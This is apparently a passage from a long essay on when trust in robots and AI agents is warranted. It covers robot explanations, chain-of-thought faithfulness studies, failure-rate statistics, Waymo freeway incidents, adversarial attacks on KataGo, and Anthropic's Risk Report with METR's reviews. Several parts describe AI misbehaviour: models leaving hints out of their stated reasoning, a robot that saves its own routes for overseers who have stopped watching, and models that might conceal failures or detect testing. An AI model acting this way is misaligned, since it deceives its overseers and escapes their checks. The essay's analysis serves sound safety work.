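Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot deviated from a person's directions and then blamed outside circumstances, its own ability or its integrity. Blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust, and blaming its integrity restored the least. People may have good reasons to react this way, but a company that wanted to keep its customers' trust could therefore program its robots to blame outside circumstances every time.

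### The same robot with a different message

These experiments measure how explanations change trust, but they don't apply the causal test, which would also require changing the robot's trustworthiness. Webb and colleagues' robot behaved identically in both groups. If the game's designers had left it stuck behind a door and displayed the same message about an evacuation, the players would have had the same information and presumably trusted it just as much.

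The same goes for most of the other studies. Lyons and colleagues varied what people heard about the departure. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues gave people two different explanations for the same explosion. The 2024 experiment did vary whether the new route turned out better or worse than the plan, but luck can affect the outcome, so it doesn't establish whether the robot was trustworthy.

Rosenthal and Carter (2021) went beyond questionnaires by giving people a task of their own to do while supervising a robot and measuring how willing they were to neglect the robot for it. An explanation of what the robot would do helped offset the effect of the robot's novelty. That is useful if the robot works well, but if it doesn't, the explanation has made people more willing to neglect a robot they should be watching.

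The students had reason to lower their ratings of the partner's benevolence after the explosion, because a partner that trades their safety for speed may do it again. Oddly, though, their ratings of its ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0 after it said that its sensor was too weak to find explosives, even though finding explosives was its job. Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission worked as an apology, and that some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. Every mission also included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have happened because nothing else exploded.

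### When the robot really is faulty

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) varied both the robot and its explanations. Their 140 participants searched buildings in a simulated town. A robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal and sent the team back to the start.

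One robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. Either robot could give its verdict alone, with a confidence level such as "78% confident", or with a list of what each of its sensors had detected. Participants rated their trust in the robot's ability from 1 to 7.

| | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the perfect robot | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
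| Trust in the faulty robot | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Correct decisions with the perfect robot | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Correct decisions with the faulty robot | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |

Without explanations, people trusted the perfect robot 2.08 points more than the faulty one. The difference was 0.03 when the explanations gave confidence levels and 0.50 when they gave sensor readings. So with explanations, people's trust depended much less on the robot's reliability, which looks like a failure of the causal test.

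But people also made much better decisions with the faulty robot when it explained itself. Its confidence tended to drop when its sensors disagreed, which often happened when it was wrong, so participants could learn to put on the gear whenever its confidence was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted this robot more because the explanations made it more useful. A faulty robot that shows when it is unsure is better than one that doesn't at fulfilling the contract "help me get through the town safely", but it is no better at fulfilling "be right about every building", so under that second contract the higher trust is a mistake. Participants rated the robot's ability in general, so we can't tell which contract they had in mind.

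In a later experiment by the same group, reported in *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), 61 people at a US military school worked with simulated robots that were wrong about 3 of every 15 buildings.

| | No explanation | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Followed the robot's advice | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Felt understanding of the robot (out of 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
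| Correctly named the faulty parts | 41.4% | 27.5% |

When the robot gave confidence levels, people trusted it more but followed its advice less often and more selectively. If a decision counts as correct when it matches what was in the building, the averages imply that people without explanations followed nearly all of the robot's wrong advice and 86% of its right advice. People given confidence levels followed about a third of the wrong advice and 90% of the right advice.

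Participants felt they understood the robot better, but they were worse at identifying which of its parts needed repair. They therefore made better decisions without meeting Jacovi and colleagues' condition of understanding the robot's true reasoning. A confidence level works more like a dashboard warning light, which a driver can act on without understanding engines, provided it comes on when something is wrong.

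In both experiments, the software filled in the robot's messages from the numbers the robot had used to decide. Nobody tested a robot whose messages always gave 97% confidence. People would presumably have trusted that robot too, at least until it had failed to detect a few gunmen.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Some evidence suggests that people respond to explanations that contain little or no useful information. Wang, Pynadath and Hill found that confidence levels made people feel they understood how the faulty robot made its decisions, although a percentage contains no information about how a robot works. They also discuss an earlier study in which Dzindolet and colleagues told people in advance why an automated aid might make mistakes. This improved trust without helping people recognize the mistakes, so Wang and colleagues liken the explanation to an "excuse".

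*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested false descriptions of a system. Participants solved word puzzles, and some believed that an adaptive AI system was helping them, although no AI was involved. This belief improved their view of the system, and the paper concludes that even a highly inaccurate description of what a system does may make people find it more usable.

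This evidence concerns descriptions of a system, not reasons given for a departure. The Harvard dormitory robot, which carried cookies and falsely announced a delivery, comes closer. The most useful experiment would compare giving overseers a false reason for an unexpected action with giving them a true one, but none of the studies here did this.

### When a language model writes the reasons

Designers can generate a delivery robot's messages directly from its route planner, so that "blocked" appears only if the planner has marked the corridor as blocked. Many newer agents run on large language models, and their explanations are more text from the same model. The model typically writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Researchers can partly test whether that text is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually influenced the answer.

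The usual method is to ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

In early tests, models usually didn't mention the hints they had followed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) marked the correct answers to some example questions with a small black square, then put a square beside a possibly wrong answer to the real question. When three reasoning models followed the square, they mentioned it 17% to 35% of the time. The best model without special training in reasoning mentioned it 3% of the time. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of hints and reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

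Newer figures are higher. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% for hints from supposedly stolen answer keys, but only 35.5% for hints claiming that the model had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation.

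These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' test, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. When Young used a different procedure to classify the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%.

An overseer may not see the reasoning, because many products show only the final answer or a short message. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that the reasoning and the answer diverged in this way in 55.4% of cases. Young describes this as models suppressing what they know, but they may have left out the hint because they were told to select an answer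 and weren't asked to explain it. In either case, an overseer who reads only the answer doesn't learn about the hint.

Hints in a quiz are also unlike most of what leads an agent to change its plans. An agent reads emails, files and web pages as it works, and any of them can influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 15 openly available models for opinions, for example on a county vote about resettling refugees. The model could learn which side the user favored either from the user's own message or from something a software tool had retrieved, such as an email chain.

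When their answers followed a user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to say in their reasoning that they had decided to follow it if the preference came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Disclosure was also less common when a model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a browsing history, than when it read the preference in a summary.

Gema and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. Instructing them to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the difference in disclosure between tools and user messages on seven models, but on four of those mainly because disclosure got worse for user messages.

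The researchers also asked another AI model to pick out the answers that had followed a preference. It ranked such an answer as more suspicious than a comparison answer 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Letting it read the answering model's reasoning raised this rate by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. For a weaker model doing the same task, reading the reasoning raised the rate by two to three points in every condition.

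Stated reasoning can still be informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that it tends to be faithful when a model needs to write out the steps to do the task at all. A model that can't work out a complicated schedule without intermediate steps has to write down at least some of the reasoning it actually uses. But it doesn't need to write out steps to copy an answer from a hint, or to turn left because a web page told it to. The paper also mentions evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

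### Testing a reason by changing the facts

Since nobody can read a model's true reasons directly, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the model does when something changes. In one of their examples, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error rate fell from 26 in 30 attempts to 1 in 30.

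The hospital could test its robot's messages the same way. If the robot reports a blocked corridor, a technician can later replay the trip in simulation with the corridor open. The explanation passes this one test if the robot then takes the corridor. If it still takes the service passage, it had another reason for doing so.

Looking inside the model cannot yet replace this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which changes to the prompt would alter the model's behavior. The agent did no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues also found that training a model on the results of such experiments made it better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect its own behavior, including in settings it hadn't trained on.

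### Reasons the supervisor can check in half a minute

The hospital supervisor can't run a simulation while the robot is moving, but she can work out how much its message should change her mind. The message is evidence that the detour is sensible only to the extent that the robot is more likely to send it when the detour is sensible than when it isn't.

Her first guesses were 60% for a real obstruction, 30% for a faulty sensor and 10% for the crowd setting. If the message "Main corridor blocked" always gives the robot's real reason, it rules out the crowd setting. But a faulty sensor would produce the same message as a cleaning crew, so the chance of a real obstruction rises only to 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%. If the robot displays the message on every detour, she learns nothing from it.

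Now suppose the message also includes "closed for cleaning, see building system", and she opens the system and finds the closure. Assume that staff log 80% of real obstructions, and that she would have a 2% chance of finding a matching entry if the detour had another cause.

| Cause of the detour | Before the message | Message always gives the real reason | Same message on every detour | Same message on every detour, and she finds the closure |
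|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstruction | 60% | 67% | 60% | 98% |
| Faulty sensor | 30% | 33% | 30% | 1% |
| Set to avoid crowds | 10% | 0% | 10% | Under 1% |

The last column doesn't depend on the robot's message being honest. Once the supervisor has used the message to find the closure herself, the detour makes sense whether or not the closure was the robot's real reason. Whether the message is faithful to that reason matters more for claims she can't check and for predicting the next trip. If the robot was actually avoiding crowds, it will take the service passage tomorrow even if the corridor is open.

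Details also help because people can check them. "Blocked outside radiology" would have told the porter, who could see only part of the corridor, where to look. If the robot were faulty, one glance could prove that message wrong, whereas "optimizing route" is harder to disprove. A language model can defend a bad detour as fluently as a good one, so fluency is almost no reason to trust an explanation.

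The supervisor has to check the agent's claim against something the agent can't change. A delivery robot probably can't add a closure to the building system, but a software agent with access to the system could, and then the entry would be little better as evidence than the agent's own message.

A true reason can also omit information the supervisor needs. In the version of the building where the robot cuts through an isolation ward, the main corridor really is closed, and the supervisor would still find the closure in the system. To catch the breach, she needs the message to include the planned route so she can compare it with the contract before the robot reaches the ward.

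## What does a good record show about actions nobody foresaw?

If the supervisor can't check the robot's reasons, she can still look at how its earlier trips turned out. Jacovi and colleagues call trust of this kind "extrinsic", because it comes from a system's behavior rather than its reasoning. A patient may trust a doctor who has made correct diagnoses for years, or who trained at a school known for strict exams, without following the doctor's reasoning.

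"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" describes extrinsic trust as trust in the way somebody evaluated the system. It is warranted only if the system can keep its contract and the evaluation would have exposed a system that couldn't. The past cases therefore have to resemble the future ones. A doctor with an excellent record of diagnosing colds may still miss malaria.

Jacovi and colleagues consider data from actual use the most representative evidence, because nobody had to guess what real cases would look like. But this data covers only the cases that happen to come up, so after a quiet year the hospital may know a lot about its robot's punctuality and nothing about what the robot does when a ward floods.

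### Twenty detours

Suppose the hospital buys another robot, C, which carries out 1,000 actions without a failure. Its failure rate may be zero, but a robot that fails on average once in 5,000 actions would also have an 82% chance of getting through 1,000 without failing. The hospital can only work out which failure rates the record makes implausible.

If a robot fails with probability p on each action, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

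(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A robot with a failure rate above this limit would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

| Successes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
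| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Robot C's 1,000 actions suggest a failure rate below 0.3%. But if only 20 of them were departures, the upper limit on the failure rate for departures is about 14%. As with robot B's average, the 0.3% figure mostly reflects routine work, not the cases the supervisor cares about. When robot C turns off the main corridor, its record can rule out a 20% chance of failure but not a 10% chance.

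To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 departures fail, the hospital would need about 3,000 departures without a failure. At 20 departures per 1,000 actions, that means 150,000 actions, or about eight years for a robot that performs 50 a day. If one departure failed, the hospital would need about 4,700 departures in total.

The limit is a cautious figure, not a best guess. One rule for making a best guess, from the mathematician Laplace, adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, then divides the first total by the second. For robot C's departures, it gives 1/22, or 4.5%. The rule treats every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand, and an engineer who knows the robot could start from a better assumption.

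### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes the trials are independent. Suppose 15 of robot C's 20 detours went around the same cleaning crew in the same week. Then the robot solved one problem and repeated the solution 14 times, so the hospital has closer to 6 independent trials than 20. With 6 trials, the limit rises to 39%.

The failure rate also has to stay the same, so successes from before a software update count only if the update didn't change what produced them. Someone has to notice the failures too, and Jacovi and colleagues add that the measure of success has to match the contract. If the log records only arrival times, a trip through the isolation ward counts as a success.

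The supervisor's own interventions can distort the record. Suppose the robot started 30 detours and she stopped the 10 that looked worst. The other 20 went well, but that record reflects her judgment as well as the robot's. If she stops checking because the record is good, she removes part of what made it good.

When a system departs from expected behavior, the assumption most likely to fail is that the next case comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. If all 20 detours avoided obstacles and the robot now asks a visitor to hold a fire door, there are no relevant trials, so the formula allows any failure rate up to 100%.

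A record is evidence about a new action if that action depends on abilities the old ones exercised. The actions don't have to be exactly alike. No two ever are, so under that standard no record would count for anything. The robot uses the same map and planner to get around a cleaning crew as to get around a burst pipe, so success with one is surely some evidence about the other. But asking a visitor for help depends on recognizing who is too frail to hold a heavy door, which no detour has ever required. The formula doesn't determine which past trials are relevant, so somebody who understands how the robot works has to decide that before putting a number in for n.

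### 275 million miles

Driverless cars have far longer records than any hospital robot. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

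Driving that distance without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before the public began to use them.

The public began to use driverless cars anyway, and ten years later one company has almost reached the first figure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving one, the upper limit on their death rate would be about 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

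But in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the contract. If the contract was not to cause deaths, the Waymo kept it, since it was standing still. The human rate also includes crashes involving stopped cars, though, so a fair comparison has to count this one. Even if it were the only one, the upper limit on Waymo's rate would rise to about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo's published comparison doesn't show whether its death rate is lower, because it groups deaths with serious injuries.

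The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are much more common. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that the 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes. This implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance can't explain a difference of that size, though a poor choice of "comparable" drivers could explain some of it.

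According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study covering about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every 30 million miles and each version were effectively a new driver. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on each version's death rate would be 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. That is surely too pessimistic, since a new version keeps most of what worked in the old one. But the mileage alone doesn't show how much of the old record applies to the new version.

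### The closed lanes on Route 101

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident in the city, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. According to the company, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

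None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which covers all of Waymo's driving. The company had been selling freeway trips in California for only a year, with a break of some weeks after similar incidents in May. Most of its 270 million miles were presumably on ordinary streets, and only a tiny fraction can have involved a closed freeway lane.

The figure also measures only crashes. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody adds to the record of safe miles, even though it has broken a rule that protects road workers and that the regulator considered part of the contract.

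The three cars met the same closure, presumably with the same software, and did the same wrong thing, so their mistakes were not independent. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the drivers behind may still read it correctly, but a fleet running the same software can repeat an error every time one of its cars meets the situation that triggers it.

To estimate how often the cars fail at closures, a regulator would need to know how many they had passed correctly. Three entries would be a failure rate of 0.1% in 3,000 closures, but 10% in 30. California is keeping its restrictions until Waymo can show that its cars detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely. By the formula, about 300 varied closures without an entry would put the failure rate below 1%. That is much easier to show than 275 million miles, because it concerns one narrow contract and a situation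 the company can seek out.

But the count would have to start after the latest fix. Waymo made corrections after the incidents in May and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

### Move 37

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone farther from the edge of the board than convention recommends at that stage. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant.

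An overseer with the power to veto AlphaGo's moves might well have vetoed this one. She would have done better to consider its record. AlphaGo had won all five of its formal games against the European champion, and then the first game against Lee. The move was new, but the rules, the board, the kind of opponent and the goal of winning were the same as before. The earlier games had tested the same ability AlphaGo needed here, which was choosing moves that lead to a win.

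The fourth game, three days later, showed the limits of that argument. Lee played a surprising move, and AlphaGo answered with several moves that again puzzled the commentators. This time the moves were bad, and AlphaGo lost. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote that AlphaGo had estimated its chance of winning at about 70% when it made its error and did not detect the problem until several moves later. An overseer who had learned from move 37 to let odd moves pass would have let these pass too, and AlphaGo's high estimate would have encouraged her to do so.

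### The ring that KataGo couldn't see

KataGo, a later program that anyone can download, became stronger than any human player after millions of games against itself. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, in which they trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength.

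The attacking program is weak at Go, and human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat a program based on KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

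Sensible players hardly ever create such rings, so KataGo's enormous record contained very little evidence about them. A larger record of the same kind would not have helped much. The formula assumes that future cases are drawn at random from the same source as past ones, but an opponent looks for a case that fails and then plays it every time. Few people try to trick a delivery robot, but an agent that reads email and web pages may well face someone trying to trick it.

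Researchers later found the weakness hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defenses: training KataGo on positions that contained the dangerous rings, putting it through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the type of neural network it used. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning 91%, 81% and 78% of their games respectively, mostly with variations on the same ring.

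A defended program's good results against the old attack were therefore little evidence of how it would do against the next one, even when the two attacks were similar. Something similar may have happened with Waymo's corrections after May, though the public reports don't explain why they failed.

### Trust earned on the expected route

A robot can also shape its own record. In a ten-round experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, one robot took the routes people expected until they trusted it, then switched to its own. It ended with more trust (0.74 out of 1) than a robot that chose between the two kinds of route at random (0.55) or one that always took its own best route. A robot that always did what people expected earned trust even faster, but was much less efficient.

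The robot decides when to switch based on how often people watch. Its model of the overseer has four levels of trust. If the robot takes an unexpected route while nobody is watching, trust rises by a level, because the overseer learns only that the job got done. If somebody is watching, trust may stay the same or drop a level. Using data from the other three groups, Zahedi and colleagues estimated that people watched in 72% of rounds at the lowest level of trust and in 23% at the highest. The robot therefore does better to save its unexpected routes for people who have mostly stopped watching.

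This worked well by the experiment's own measure, which added the cost of the robot's routes to the time people spent watching. The total averaged 156 for the adaptive robot and 3,170 for the one that always took the expected route. Much of that gap comes from the map reserved for the highest level of trust, where the expected route cost 500 and the robot's own route cost 19. Six trips along that expected route would account for almost all of the 3,170. On the other three maps, the expected routes cost between 8 and 17, and the robot's own routes cost between 6 and 8.

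The study began with 79 participants, nearly all of them engineering and computer science students. Zahedi and colleagues excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of its behavior. That is reasonable for comparing the robots, but it removes the people who were quickest to stop checking, whom a bad robot would hurt most.

The method has an obvious gap as a way of earning warranted trust. When the robot first takes its own route, its record includes only expected routes. Its early successes show that it can follow a path the overseer would have chosen, but not that its map is better than hers. A robot with a wrong map could have earned the same trust by following the same routes in the early rounds, then begun to follow its wrong map just as people stopped watching.

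The model avoids this problem by assuming that the robot understands the task correctly. For a robot that is unsure of its understanding, Zahedi and colleagues suggest a large penalty for unwatched failures, which would keep the robot from earning complete trust. The penalty helps only if the robot knows it may be wrong. If the robot is certain that a closure is still in effect when it ended yesterday, the penalty won't change what it does, because it expects no failure.

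The same framework allows a better option, because it counts a route as expected if the robot explains it well enough beforehand that the overseer would then choose it herself. The robot could therefore take its own routes early on, explaining them first, while people are still watching closely. This would take more time at first, but people's trust would then be based on a record of departures. Zahedi and colleagues leave open whether trust grows the same way when the robot changes people's expectations as when it meets them.

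### Harmless because it is weak

A record can also be clean because the system was never able to do much damage. Suppose the hospital robot has passed the isolation ward a thousand times and never gone in, but the ward has a heavy door and the robot has no arm to open it. Those trips are weak evidence that the robot respects the rule. If the hospital fits an arm, it can infer almost nothing from them about what the robot will do.

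This problem arises on a larger scale in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It covers, among other things, the danger that the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Anthropic rated this risk as low for its models as of July. The rating in February had been "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

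Anthropic argues partly from extrinsic trust carried over from one model to the next, reasoning that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. A commentary on the report, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, calls this second claim the most important in the argument.

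METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

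The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR reports that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

A simple calculation shows why limited capability is a poor reason to trust the next model. The chance of harm on a task is roughly

P(harm) = P(the model tries something harmful) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

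A model's clean record may not warn anyone about the harm its successor will cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries something harmful on 1% of tasks and succeeds in 1% of those attempts. It causes harm on 1 task in 10,000, so it has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without causing any. Its successor tries just as often but succeeds half the time. It causes harm on 1 task in 200, or about five times in the next 1,000 tasks.

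Counting attempts as well as harm would help. In 1,000 tasks, the weaker model would have made about ten harmful attempts, and a developer who saw them would know that only its incompetence had prevented harm. Counting attempts requires good monitoring, so METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring matter more than they might seem to while the models are weak.

The limits on capability are also changing. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and inclinations will change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low for the July models, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for that risk. Two weeks later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving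 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A stronger model's record can also be less reliable, because the failure-rate formula counts only the failures that somebody notices. A delivery robot can't hide a late dose, and a weak model that tries to hide something will usually do it badly. A model that is good at concealment, or that can tell when someone is testing it, could fail many times and still have a clean record.

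## Can tests show how a machine will act in situations nobody has listed?

The delivery robot's track record grows slowly and covers only the kinds of departure that have already come up. The hospital might learn more from a few well-chosen tests. Some researchers look for the moments when a wrong action would do the most damage and check what the robot does then. Others try to find out what the robot values, so they can predict its choices in situations they have never tested.

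### Moments that matter

Most of a robot's choices have little effect on how things turn out. On an empty highway, a self-driving car can drift slightly left or slow down a little without any harm. But if a car in front slams on its brakes, the self-driving car has to slow down at once. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls situations where the choice of action matters this much "critical states". It proposes showing people how a robot acts in its critical states before they decide whether to use it.

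The robot's own estimates determine which states are critical. A robot that learns by trial and error often learns a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which is the total reward it expects if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. A situation is critical if

highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over all actions > t

where t is a threshold that the tester sets. The left side is what the robot expects to lose by acting at random instead of taking its best action. Here are some invented values for a hospital robot with four possible actions and a threshold of 20.

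| Situation | Q for each action | Highest minus average | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 90, 90, 88, 88 | 1 | No |
| Patient steps out in front | 90, 10, 10, 10 | 60 | Yes |

A person who sees the list can reject the robot if it takes the wrong action in a critical situation, treats a trivial situation as critical, or leaves out a situation that she considers critical. If she accepts the robot, she can leave it alone in the critical situations she has seen it handle and take over in any that the list didn't cover.

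### Pong and passing cars

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to such lists using the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They divided 72 online participants into six groups of about a dozen. Five groups saw lists of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. One list was correct, one was incomplete, one showed a wrong action, and two included situations that weren't critical. The sixth group saw no list and learned only that the program won 95% of its games. Everyone then looked at six game situations and said whether they would take control.

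Participants who had seen a wrong action trusted the program significantly less than those who had seen the correct list. A gap or needless entries in the list did not significantly lower trust, though participants who had seen these flaws tended to take control somewhat more often.

Even with the correct list, almost half of the participants took control in a critical situation similar to one where they had just seen the program act correctly. The method implies that they should have left the program in control, but taking over carried no penalty, and one correct action is weak evidence for anyone who thinks the next ball matters. Participants with the list still tended to intervene less than those who knew only the 95% figure.

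The second study used two driving programs that Huang and colleagues had trained, one for 10,000 rounds and the other for 3,000. The programs crashed at nearly the same rate, once every 700 time steps for the better one and once every 640 for the worse. But the worse program failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle. The researchers took the most critical 10% of 10,000 time steps, sorted them into ten groups of similar situations, and picked the most critical one from each group.

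Sixty participants judged both programs. A third saw the ten critical states, a third saw a minute of ordinary driving, and a third saw randomly chosen situations. Only those who saw the critical states took control from the worse program significantly more often than from the better one. They also rated their trust in the better program higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

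This comes close to the causal test of warranted trust, because when the researchers changed the quality of the driving, people's willingness to rely on it changed too. Critical states showed a difference between the programs that was barely visible in their crash rates. But people who saw these states took control from both programs less often than the other groups did, so the method made them more discriminating but also more willing to let a bad program keep driving.

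### What the robot leaves off its list

The robot's estimates determine the list, so a danger it hasn't learned about won't appear there. Suppose the hospital robot doesn't know that the isolation ward is off limits. At the turn into the ward, it might value its four actions at 90, 86, 86 and 86. The highest value is only 3 above the average, so the most important choice of the trip looks about as minor as drifting left in an empty corridor.

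The supervisor would have to notice that the ward is missing. Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger who sees that a car's list includes pedestrians on a crosswalk but nobody crossing elsewhere, and who therefore watches for them, which would take unusual alertness. In the Pong study, the gap in the list had no significant effect on trust, although a gap is potentially the most dangerous of the three errors. The researchers suggest that people assumed the program could handle the missing case because Pong is so simple. A ten-item list will also leave out many situations that the robot handles well, so an omission doesn't prove that the robot can't handle the situation.

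The formula can also miss a situation in which one action is very bad, even when the robot's values are right. Suppose the robot can choose among 20 routes, of which 19 are worth 90 and the one through the isolation ward is worth 0. The average is 85.5, only 4.5 less than the best route, and that difference is well below the threshold. The formula measures only how bad a random choice would be on average, and here a random choice would usually turn out fine. A cautious tester could compare the best action with the worst one instead, but her list would be much longer.

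### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, adapt the idea by using the human's values to determine which situations are critical. The hospital knows about the isolation ward, so the ward would be on its list. In their experiments on small grid maps, this test included many redundant questions and needed careful tuning of the threshold. Their main and more ambitious proposal is a kind of "driver's test" with as few questions as possible, which a person could give to any agent to find out whether it shares her values.

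By values they mean a reward function, a rule that scores every situation. A robot is aligned with a person if, wherever it starts, its behavior earns as high a total score under her rule as any behavior could. For approximate alignment, it may fall short by at most a small amount ε:

best possible score − robot's score ≤ ε, from every starting situation

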